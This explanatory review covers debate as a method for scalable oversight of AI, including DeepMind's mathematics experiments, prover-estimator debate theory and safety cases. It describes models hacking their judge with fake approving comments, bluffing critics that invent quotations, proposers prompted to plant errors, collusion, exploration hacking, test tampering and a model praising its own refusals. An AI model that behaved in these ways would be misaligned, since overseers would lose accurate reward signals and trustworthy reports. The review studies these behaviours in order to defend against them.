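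Identifying the judge-only model that scored 72.6% required knowing the correct answers. Without them, a developer would probably have stopped training too early or too late. In debate, accuracy levelled off after about 40% of training, so any model saved after that would have been about as good as any other.

Debate helps much less when a developer has some labelled problems, because they could use those to stop judge-only training near its peak and end up only about two percentage points below debate. Debate's advantage is therefore greatest on tasks where nobody can check whether it is working, and the developer would have to trust that accuracy holds up there as it did in mathematics.

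In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say that their real target is such "fuzzy" tasks, including writing well, open-ended research, and producing code that passes tests and is also maintainable. They suggest measuring progress on these tasks with a stronger judge that plays no part in training. That would help, but it wouldn't fully replace known correct answers, because a stronger judge can be fooled too. GPT-4.1 gave high marks to a model that had learned to refuse requests and praise its own refusals.

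### What the proposer learned without a critic

In judge-only training, the proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob, the critic, even though these runs had no critic. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unjustified shortcuts, and sometimes declared the problem flawed.

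In one published example problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9, in order, to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types from the top whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The task is to find how many different orders the remaining letters might be typed in after lunch.

The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive immediately after letter 8 and be the next one typed. The order would then depend only on which of the first seven letters were left, giving 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive after some of the other letters. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing these over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704.

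The solution didn't address this. Instead, it included a statement that Bob could find no flaws, several invented approving remarks from the judge, and the words "Easy win". The judge accepted the solution. Its evaluation repeated most of the argument but put letter 9 last, although the proposer had put it first, and the judge missed the discrepancy.

During judge-only training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so the cause must be what the proposer wrote. The proposer had apparently learned to write solutions in a style that made the judge check less.

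### What the two players learned in debate

The proposer did not develop these habits in debate, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge kept working through solutions step by step. Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly why, but one plausible reason is that a fake statement from Bob is not much use when the real Bob speaks next and says the opposite.

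The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

A good critique could be very short. In one problem, the proposer had to minimize a product of two sums, and its method depended on a cubic equation having three positive roots. The proposer found a condition the equation must meet and assumed that the smallest value this condition allowed could occur. The critic replied that at this value the equation has only one real root. The judge checked the claim, agreed, and rejected the solution. The proposer's answer was about 15.86, and the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, so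 a rough estimate would not have exposed the mistake.

Even here, the judge did not work out the right answer. It tried several approaches, gave up, and concluded that the answer must be wrong because the reasoning was faulty. This inference is usually safe, but faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge asked only about the final answer may have to solve the problem itself after finding a flaw. This removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, since the judge should only need to check one disputed step.

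In another debate, the critic attacked a correct solution. The problem asked when three logarithms form a geometric sequence, and the critic claimed the proposer had mishandled the case where the first term is zero. The judge worked through the case, found the proposer had handled it correctly, and upheld the solution. These debates show what the judge could do, but not how often it did so, because the researchers selected them as illustrations.

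In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues explain that they do not need the critic to be honest, because after training they would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They want the critic to argue as strongly as it can against every solution, even if it sometimes lies, because a solution that holds up against such arguments is more likely to be right.

This makes sense only if strong attacks work better on wrong solutions than on right ones. But alongside real criticism, the critic used bold text and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The researchers think this was judge hacking, and they had to limit the length of the critiques to control it.

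### Testing later checkpoints against earlier ones

Self-play win rates can't show whether the players are still learning, so Kenton and colleagues tested each player against versions of its opponent from 5% of training earlier and later.

These invented figures show how such a test works. Each is the proposer's win rate, and the dashes mark pairings too far apart to be included.

| | Proposer at 20% | Proposer at 25% | Proposer at 30% |
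|---|---|---|---|
| Critic at 20% | 60% | 64% | – |
| Critic at 25% | 56% | 60% | 64% |
| Critic at 30% | – | 56% | 60% |

Each row shows that a later proposer does better against the same critic, and each column shows that a later critic does better against the same proposer. The win rate is always 60% when both players come from the same point in training, so those matches alone don't reveal the improvement.

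In the real tests, the critic improved during roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer until about 40%. After that, neither player improved consistently. Validation accuracy levelled off at the same point, so the players had probably stopped learning. It isn't clear why they stopped short of the accuracy that RLVR reached.

The researchers also saw no clear sign of *cycling*, in which players keep switching between strategies that beat each other without making overall progress. However, each test compared versions only 5% of training apart, so it could have missed a slow cycle. The tests also used a single debate set-up and measured success with the judge rather than skill at mathematics.

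### How strong the evidence is

The collapse of judge-only training is much more certain than the two-point difference in peak accuracy. The collapse appeared when the researchers pooled three runs with different random seeds, and Kenton and colleagues say a single model learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried.

The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than judge-only training's. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident, because the calculation treats every graded answer as independent. The model sometimes answers the same question several times, and its answers to a hard question tend to succeed or fail together. The published intervals imply about 9,600 answers for judge-only training and 6,600 for debate. If this repetition made them equivalent to only a quarter as many independent answers, the probability would fall to about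 93%.

Counting answers also gives little indication of how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training. There were only three judge-only runs and four debate runs. If the method made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that all four debate runs beat all three others, so a perfect separation would be only moderately strong evidence. The debate runs also differed from each other, since three had different word limits and the fourth had a different prompt for the critic. The researchers found similar peaks across the word limits, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular word limit.

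The way they chose the peaks may also have favoured debate. For each run, they picked the best short stretch of training using the same validation answers they then used to measure its accuracy, which tends to select stretches that were partly lucky. Each stretch of a debate run contained roughly 1,600 answers, so chance could move the result by about one percentage point. On a flat plateau, the best of ten independent stretches would look about one and a half points better than the plateau's true accuracy. Luck probably inflated the judge-only result too, but by less, because judge-only training stayed near its peak more briefly and each stretch contained more answers. Average accuracy over the whole plateau would be a safer figure for debate.

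The 45% is even less certain, because it also depends on the RLVR result, which comes from a single run with an interval of about 75.9% to 78.7%. Across that interval, the formula gives anywhere from a third to two thirds of the gap, even if the other two peaks are exactly right. The RLVR run's reward on the training problems also began to fall about 40% of the way through training, although accuracy on the validation problems had apparently levelled off by then.

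Debate might have delayed the hacking simply by changing the model more slowly, rather than through the critic. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the *learning rate*, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its value in judge-only training. Also, only half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions.

A rough calculation suggests that the lower learning rate does not fully explain the difference. If both methods ran for the same number of updates, a full debate run would change the model about as much as the first 25% of judge-only training. By 30% of the way through training, the judge-only proposer was already impersonating the judge or the critic in about 90% of its solutions, whereas the debate proposer did not do so even late in training. However, the effects of updates don't simply add up, and Kenton and colleagues do not report the obvious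 control, a judge-only run at the lower learning rate.

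## What the DeepMind result depends on

Kenton and colleagues had to lower the learning rate, among other adjustments, before two-player training would work. Limiting the length of critiques mattered more, because without a limit the critic dominated the game and the benefit of debate disappeared. Other experiments show how much of the main result remains when the judge, the players' instructions, the amount of data or the rules change.

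### Word limits keep the critic from taking over

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and it soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy also collapsed. The judge favoured longer critiques. The critic can also tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, whereas the proposer must write one that survives any attack. When almost every solution loses, the proposer has little to learn from.

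The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, but did not limit solutions or private reasoning. The critic's prompt stated the limit, and exceeding it reduced the reward in proportion to the excess. The proposer kept learning under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic grew more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers report no runs with limits above 150 words, so it is unclear how long critiques can get before training breaks down.

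The judge also had some protection from its instructions, which were to ignore persuasive language, expect attacks on correct solutions, and reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it, since the proposer might invent one. Even so, Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless something restricts the players. Their main result is therefore only about debate with very short critiques.

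A short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. The successful critique of the cubic equation fitted into fewer than 100 words only because the whole solution rested on one false assumption. A flaw in a long program or a research plan could take much longer to explain. If the critic can't explain it, the judge may accept the solution, and the proposer then learns that such flaws aren't penalized.

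A limit that is too loose may also be hard to notice when nobody knows the answers. On these mathematics problems, the model was right about two thirds of the time or more, so a critic that won nearly every debate had to be misleading the judge. On a task where nobody knows how many solutions are good, a critic that wins 90% of its debates might be misleading the judge, or most of the solutions might be bad.

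### A weaker judge gains from a rebuttal

To test a judge that could not solve the problems itself, the researchers stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and capped its visible answer at fewer than 50 words. Judge-only training then led to hacking sooner. Debate with one critique did better, and adding a rebuttal did best, both in how well verdicts tracked the truth and in proposer accuracy. With the rebuttal, proposer accuracy nearly matched that of two-turn debate under the full-strength judge. The rebuttal had not helped in preliminary runs with the full-strength judge, whose verdicts stayed reliable without it.

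With the rebuttal, the weakened judge started out less accurate than the full-strength judge in two-turn debate, but its accuracy fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this rate matters more than the starting level. That is plausible, since a weak judge can keep training the proposer as long as its accuracy doesn't keep falling.

The players' arguments were less encouraging. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed by making up quotations or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid criticisms were almost all about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed when there was no rebuttal. When the proposer could reply, it used bold text, capital letters and accusations of its own, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The rebuttal may have helped because a false quotation is easy to expose. The researchers call the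 improvement a tentative positive sign but admit that they had hoped for better behaviour from both players.

In one published debate from these runs, the problem was to find *x* + *y* given *y* = ¾*x* and *x*^*y* = *y*^*x*. The proposer correctly found 448/81. The critic named no error and only urged the judge to examine an unnecessary passage about where a function rises and falls. The proposer called this baseless. The judge upheld the solution in a few sentences, relying on the calculation and never mentioning the rebuttal. It might therefore have reached the same verdict without the rebuttal, although the researchers present the case as one where the rebuttal rescued a correct solution.

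Part of the rebuttal's advantage could also come from slower training on solutions, which make up only about a third of each batch in a three-turn debate, compared with half in a two-turn debate.

Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss rebuttals just because they don't help prompted models. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made almost no difference to their judges, but said this was not evidence against using rebuttals in training. Their critic had never learned to bluff, so the proposer had less to rebut.

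### Training overrides instructions to deceive

In another set of runs, the proposer was prompted to deceive the judge. Its instructions were to solve the problem in private, plant one subtle error that changed the final answer, and make everything else look rigorous.

Early in training, the proposer followed its instruction to be wrong, but clumsily. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest whole number *n* for which *n* and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are eight different numbers when rounded down. The proposer made a simplifying assumption, showed that it failed in every case it tried, and gave 1,024 as the answer anyway. The judge got confused and at one point asserted that 1,024 was the known answer. It eventually noticed that the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2, and rejected the solution. The correct answer is 4,096, which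 was one of the numbers the proposer had discarded. In other solutions, the proposer mentioned that it was supposed to be wrong.

Accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to a similar peak, and by then the proposer was solving problems as if it had never received the instruction. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error. Accuracy also recovered in judge-only training, so the recovery is not specific to debate. Afterwards, the judge-only model began hacking the judge, and debate protected against this.

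The reward overrode the critic's "Honest Broker" prompt just as easily. An alternative prompt instructed the critic to make the strongest case against every solution and, if it could find no error, to point the judge to the part most worth checking. Critics trained with either prompt developed the same habits of attacking and quibbling.

In the runs where the critic invented errors for the weakened judge, the critic was prompted to bring about the wrong verdict and the proposer was prompted to give wrong answers. Together, the two prompts amount to an instruction to collude, because a critic that follows them will defend the proposer's wrong answers. Defending them lowers the critic's reward, and the proposer's accuracy recovered despite the prompts. Training probably failed to stop the critic from inventing errors because the critic's prompt and reward both favour getting correct solutions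 rejected.

Kenton and colleagues rightly call this a relatively mild stress test. The prompt adds one instruction to a model that is otherwise inclined to solve problems. The model follows it imperfectly, so training has some correct answers to reinforce from the start. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might deceive more reliably. It might also answer correctly while a judge was grading it and deceive people later, which accuracy during training would not reveal.

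In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win. Models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. The researchers plan to start with models that are not inclined to collude, and to keep training from rewarding collusion.

### Persuasion generalizes more easily than mathematics

When the researchers trained on a random fifth of the problems, everything happened faster, including the hacking. Under RLVR, the reward rose faster on the training problems but ended lower on the validation problems, a clear case of overfitting. Judge-only training also overfitted, but much less.

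Kenton and colleagues conclude from this that skill at persuading the judge generalizes more easily than skill at solving problems. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas different problems require different mathematics. They are still investigating why the gap between training and validation is so much larger for RLVR.

This gives some support to the worry at Arcadia Alignment about "universal" judge hacking. It also means a developer can't assume hacking will stay limited to the problems where it started, because a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model habits that it then uses everywhere.

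### Simpler ways of helping the judge

Debate is complicated to train, so the researchers also tried two ways of making a single model's work easier to judge. Neither did as well as ordinary judge-only training.

One approach was to show the judge two solutions to the same problem, both written by the model, and reward the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would make the flaws in a wrong one more obvious. Instead, the model learned to hack the judge faster than in a baseline with the same number of judgements, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. This is likely to happen because the two solutions are often both right or both wrong. If the model were right 70% of the time and its two attempts were independent, both would be right in 49% of comparisons and both wrong in 9%. In that combined 58%, the judge would have to choose on some other basis,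 such as style. The real share is probably higher, since attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Comparing two cases side by side did help the judge in the NYU experiment, but there one answer was always right and the other always wrong.

The other method required the proposer to write its solution in numbered steps, each under a character limit, so that the judge could check one step at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary judge-only training and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that the model put effort into the format that could have gone into the mathematics.

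### Whether the critic needs training

Kenton and colleagues also tried debates that could end in a draw, and debates in which the critic was an existing model, accessed through an API and not trained. Both did about as well as judge-only training or worse. They conclude from this that training the critic along with the proposer is essential, though they describe the runs as preliminary and give no figures.

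Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that optimizing the prompted critic made no measurable difference. The two experiments differ in many ways. The right-hand column describes DeepMind's main set-up, and the runs with frozen critics presumably shared most of it.

| | Arcadia Alignment | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the proposer | Best of up to 20 solutions | Reinforcement learning |
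| Critiques behind each solution's score | Average over up to 50 | One |
| Critic's instructions | Never concede | Confirm correct solutions (default prompt) |
| Private reasoning by debaters | None | Allowed |
| Judge's score | Probability of answering "yes" | Share of eight reasoned votes |
| Problems | 28 in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs | Large set of competition mathematics |

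How strongly the proposer is optimized probably matters most. If neither the critic nor the judge ever changes, together they form one fixed source of reward. Kenton and colleagues hypothesize in the blog post that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent it is. Picking the best of 20 solutions may be far too weak to find those flaws, while a full training run finds them. In that case both findings could be correct, and a prompted critic would help at first and fail later. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that optimizing the critic might help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the prompted one.

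The frozen critics may also have been bad critics. DeepMind's critic often conceded early in training, and a frozen critic with the same prompt might have kept conceding throughout. Arcadia Alignment's prompt forbade conceding. Ability could also matter, because Elasky and colleagues found that a prompted critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much stronger than Arcadia Alignment's judge. Kenton and colleagues do not name the models they used as frozen critics, so readers cannot tell whether those models met this condition.

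Noise is another possible explanation, because a proposer in training faces one critique at a time, without the averaging that helped in Arcadia Alignment's tests. The judge's reasoning is a less likely explanation, because letting the judge reason hardly changed the results of those tests.

Some evidence from outside debate favours training the critic. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a critic to name one likely fault in a response, such as a false claim in a biography or a test that a program would fail. If an external checker confirmed the fault, the critic earned the reward; otherwise, the model that wrote the response did. In one test on eight-sentence biographies, this method scored 0.889 for factual precision, compared with 0.867 for a method that checked every claim and needed about six times as many checks. Wu and colleagues report that critics worked better when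 they kept learning than when they were fixed.

However, the critic in *RLAC* gains nothing from a false accusation, because the checker will reject it. In DeepMind's game, a false accusation gets the same reward as a true one if the judge believes it. *RLAC* therefore shows that training a critic is worthwhile when false accusations aren't rewarded, which is easier to arrange with a reliable checker. Researchers could settle the question for debate by training the same proposer twice, once against a strong frozen critic that never concedes and once against a critic that learns.

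### Critics trained on the true answers

DeepMind's critic stopped improving fairly early, so the researchers checked whether it had reached the limit of its ability. In two experiments, they froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers.

In one experiment, the critic earned reward for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. In the other, it earned reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones. It improved only slowly at this. The critic could learn to recognise errors, but it had trouble persuading the judge.

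Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. If they are hard to change, the critic would have few problems to learn from, because it can learn only from those where a critique can change the verdict.

The researchers did not study the transcripts from these experiments, so the cause is uncertain. But if the judge is the obstacle, a more perceptive critic will not improve debate much. In the ordinary game, the critic can also earn reward by exploiting the judge's blind spots, which seems easier to learn than convincing the judge of the truth.

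### Tasks without checkable answers

The researchers kept the true answers out of the reward in their main debate runs but relied on them when designing the game. They used the answers to find that critiques of unlimited length ruined accuracy, that short ones did not, and that comparing pairs of solutions did not work. A developer working on essays or research plans could not tune debate this way, and would have to use settings from mathematics without knowing whether they still worked.

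Those tasks may also be harder for the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling a persuasive argument from a sound one when no objective answer exists. They also point out that their judge and debaters have similar architectures and training, whereas people overseeing a far more capable AI might fail in quite different ways. But they think developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, and the experiment resembles that situation more closely.

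In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues describe a future in which people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, instead of judging individual outputs. The main purpose would be to keep mistakes in the reward from teaching models bad general habits. For example, a coding agent that earns reward by altering the tests it should pass might learn that the ends justify the means. A critic that reported the alteration could stop training from reinforcing it.

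The researchers plan to extend debate to such tasks and to reduce hacking in the later turns, perhaps with different protocols or new rules for the judge. They also want to balance the game in ways that leave the critic more room to explain itself, and to find out whether debate training reduces deception, scheming and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The experiments on mathematics did not measure any of these three behaviors directly.

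## Whether self-play reaches the equilibrium that the theory assumes

The players in DeepMind's debate runs stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, with the proposer still less accurate than RLVR could make it. A player may stop improving because no better strategy exists or because training can't find one. The guarantees for debate cover only the first case, because they apply at an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In a well-designed game, the proposer answers truthfully at every equilibrium, but players that have stopped improving may not have reached one.

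A strategy here is a model's whole way of playing across all questions. To measure how far two players are from equilibrium, researchers would hold one player's strategy fixed and find the largest gain the other could make by changing its own. In practice they have to search for that gain by training the other player further, and that training may stop at the same strategy even if a better one exists.

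### How training can stop short

Training can circle an equilibrium without reaching it. Suppose a proposer can't solve some kind of problem, so it hides its error in either a calculation or an assumption, and the critic has room to check only one. At equilibrium both choose at random with even odds, because any preference gives the opponent something to exploit. Let the proposer choose the calculation with probability ½ + *x*, and let the critic check it with probability ½ + *y*. The proposer's win rate is ½ − 2*xy*. If each player takes a step of size η in the direction that raises its own win rate, *x* changes by −2η*y* and *y* by 2η*x*, so

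$$x_{\text{new}}^2 + y_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 + 4\eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

Each training step takes the players further from equilibrium. The critic follows the proposer to calculations, the proposer moves to assumptions, and the cycle repeats. The win rate averages about 50% throughout, so it doesn't reveal the cycle. A penalty for deviating from the starting model can damp the cycling, but it also pulls the players towards that model, which may not be near the equilibrium. DeepMind's tests between nearby checkpoints could have missed a slow cycle of this kind.

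Weak exploration can also stall training. Suppose a critic wins 40% of its debates by quibbling about wording, and would win 60% by working out a full counterexample but only 10% by offering half of one. Small changes away from quibbling reduce its reward, so it keeps quibbling. This is a *local* equilibrium, because only a large change would help.

One player may also learn much faster than the other. DeepMind's critic pulled ahead until the researchers limited the length of its output. If the critic learns too slowly, the proposer can settle into shortcuts that a better critic would have exposed.

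### Smoothed best responses

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how players could learn a game with as many moves as there are possible statements. It measures a player's *regret*, which is how much more the player would have won by repeating the single best move in every round. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret per round shrinks to zero, their play averaged over all rounds approaches equilibrium.

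A player that learns by always playing the best reply to its opponent's past moves is predictable. If the critic always checks the place where the proposer has hidden more errors, the proposer can hide the next error in the other place. A *smoothed best response* adds random noise to the tally of past errors in each place before the critic chooses. The noise makes the critic hard to predict when the tallies are close and rarely changes its choice when they are far apart.

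Smoothing can greatly reduce worst-case regret in a large game. With *N* possible moves, the worst-case regret of an efficient player limited to exact best replies grows with √*N*. With smoothing, regret over *T* rounds grows only with √(*T* ln *N*). If a statement is 1,000 bits long, √*N* is 2⁵⁰⁰, while ln *N* is about 693. Ignoring constants, a smoothed player's average regret would fall to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds.

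These results assume that a player can find its best reply, which weak exploration may prevent. They also apply to the average of play over all of training, but a developer normally keeps the last version of a model. In the example above, that version could be anywhere on the spiral.

The experiment in the same paper gives little evidence about learning, because Chen and colleagues did not train any models. They prompted GPT-3.5 to debate and judge 100 questions from the easier half of QuALITY. The judge stated its probabilities after each round, and the researchers tried adding noise to the probabilities each debater saw, sampling the debaters' words more randomly, or both. The judge chose the right answer more often with both changes than with neither (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test). A two-tailed test would give about 0.09, and this was the best of three variants, so the improvement could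 easily be chance.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even well-trained players may be unable to play the strategy that the original theory relied on. In the 2018 prime-counting example, Bob could always tell which half of Alice's count was false. With the obfuscated arguments that Arnesen and colleagues warned about, both players may know that an argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it in a reasonable amount of time.

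*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two huge primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no actual factor. Bob can show with a quick test that the number is not prime, but to show which claim is false he would have to find a factor, and much of modern cryptography relies on this being infeasible. Under the original rules Bob must pick one range to dispute, and he will probably pick a true claim and lose. The same problem arose without prompting in earlier experiments with human debaters.

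In *prover–estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can check what remains. Alice earns reward when Bob's estimates are wrong in the direction she predicted, and Bob loses the same amount.

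Suppose Alice claims that each of ten ranges contains no factor, and exactly one of these claims is false. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten more, his error shrinks to at most one point. Hiding the flaw therefore gains her almost nothing.

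But Bob can also cast doubt on sound arguments by giving many subclaims slightly low probabilities. The protocol is useful only for arguments that withstand this, a condition called *stability*. An argument is stable if, when the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds do. Overturning the majority would mean discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. A proof that fails if any of its 50 steps fails has a ρ of 50.

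The protocol rejects unstable arguments, which is safe but unhelpful. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of such arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to a program that checks proofs. But debate training has done best so far in mathematics, so those results give little indication of how well debaters would train under the new protocol.

The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error in 2026. Irving thinks that experiments since 2018 have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and he hopes for datasets built to provoke them.

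### What the proof leaves to training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε at any approximate equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. "Approximate" is strict here. Neither player may be able to gain as much as

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

by changing strategy, where *d* sets the number of levels in the debate. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the denominator is 256. To guarantee that Alice is right 95% of the time, ε must be 0.01, so neither player can be leaving more than about 0.00004 of reward unclaimed, when the last round alone can pay up to 1. Training could do well without meeting this condition, but then the theorem would not explain why.

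The learning signal is weak, though stronger than it would be if Bob chose subclaims at random. With ten subclaims per level, random choice would need on the order of 10³ = 1,000 debates to expose one flaw, while the new protocol needs on the order of 4³ = 64 to give a useful signal. However, the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so Alice has to keep the number of subclaims small.

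The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not how to train him. It constructs him by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the true answers, and finding those answers would take exponential computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this procedure "cannot be run". Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar Bob.

They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against something close to his best response. DeepMind's main runs instead trained the two roles equally and used a single set of weights for both.

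Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell whether training has worked from Alice's average reward, because a dishonest Alice earns less against a good Bob. This would help on questions without known answers. But Alice also earns a high reward against a poorly trained Bob, so the test works only if developers already have reason to believe Bob is well trained.

### Training in a safety case

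*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer would have to show to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. One of the four main claims the developer would have to support is that training has reached an approximate *global* equilibrium, where even a large change of strategy would gain a player little.

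The evidence that self-play reaches the equilibrium the theory assumes is uneven. A proof could show that efficient players exist at such an equilibrium, and a developer could show that training has settled by checking that further training brings little improvement. It is much harder to show that training has settled at the right equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that games of this kind can be solved quickly if they are small enough to write out as a table, but acknowledge that debate is not one of them. They have no good evidence that training will avoid local equilibria. They also worry that turning a model's intuitions into step-by-step arguments may require enormous debates.

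The main concern for the safety case is *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that would earn high reward so that training doesn't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might hold back a good counterargument that it wants to keep hidden from people. The safety case therefore requires *exploration guarantees*, which are evidence that the debaters are not passing up much reward. Nobody knows how to provide these yet. One idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much reward they earn. Another is to freeze one debater and keep training the other, then check whether the frozen debater's reward falls.

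The second test would also roughly measure the distance from equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues nearly ran it when they froze the proposer and trained only the critic, but they also changed the critic's reward, so the result doesn't show how much the original critic could still have gained.

Buhl and colleagues want training to continue after deployment, because players that were near equilibrium on one set of questions may not be near it on another. They do not think a strong safety case is possible yet. Experiments so far mostly address narrower points. Elasky and colleagues, for example, say theirs test one prerequisite, whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal.

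### A prover that barely changed

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models in prover–estimator debate on QuALITY questions. They started both players from the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but trained them separately. When a debate reached a simple enough claim, a stronger model (GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) checked it several times, and a majority vote decided.

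The estimator trained in every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger model's verdicts. The prover trained once every five iterations, using GRPO and a penalty for moving away from its starting point. This schedule follows the advice to let the estimator (Bob) adapt faster than the prover (Alice).

Neither player learned much. The estimator's error kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its policy's measured distance from the starting model's hardly changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a printed debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims have little to do with the claims they should support, and the estimator stays near 50% even though it can read the story.

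Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is "structural", meaning that gradient training doesn't turn the game's incentives into the behaviour that the theory predicts at equilibrium. Their results do not support this. If the mismatch were structural, players would learn to earn more reward but become less truthful. This prover did not learn to earn more reward, so the results are not evidence of what behaviour the incentives would produce.

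We can learn even less about the game from the estimator's failure, because Guan and Hou trained it directly on labels, without the zero-sum reward from the theory. If a model can't learn from labels which claims about a story are true, the problem is in the model, the labels or the training settings, regardless of the game.

The training schedule may explain much of the prover's failure, since it gave the prover at most 20 updates in 100 iterations. Small models can learn quickly from a usable reward. The 0.5-billion-parameter model in Wang's experiment had made substantial progress toward fooling its judge after 26 updates. But this prover had few updates, a penalty that held it back, and rewards that Guan and Hou describe as only weakly correlated with correctness. A longer run would have taken a lot of time, as the 8-billion-parameter version needed four days to complete 120 iterations.

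Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and the absence of any test for obfuscated arguments among their paper's limitations. They also describe two baselines, a single model and an ordinary recursive debate, but report results for neither. If the single model had also failed to improve when rewarded for correct answers, that would have suggested that the training set-up was the cause.

The plan for future work is more convincing than the diagnosis. The plan is to make the labels reliable, then train the estimator alone until it is well calibrated, and only then train the two players together. If the prover then learned to earn more reward while its answers got worse, that would be evidence of a mismatch.

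### When the judge makes the equilibrium wrong

Better training helps only if the equilibrium is good, which depends on the judge. Suppose a judge is right in 70% of debates. If its errors are random, the truthful side wins 70% of the time on every question, so truth remains the best strategy. If it is always wrong about the same 30% of questions, the best strategy on those questions is to argue for the false answer. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. They also warn that more exploration may not help when the reward is bad. A player that explores more is more likely to find the judge's systematic errors.

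The new protocol doesn't remove this problem, because a person still decides the last claim. In ordinary debate the judge has even more influence. As *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show in theory that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they share all their errors, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, and an argument that fools one judge fools all three.

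AI judges are much closer to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax models. By the earlier formula for correlated judges, ten judges with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.05 independent ones, and ten at 0.7 are worth about 1.4. Mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

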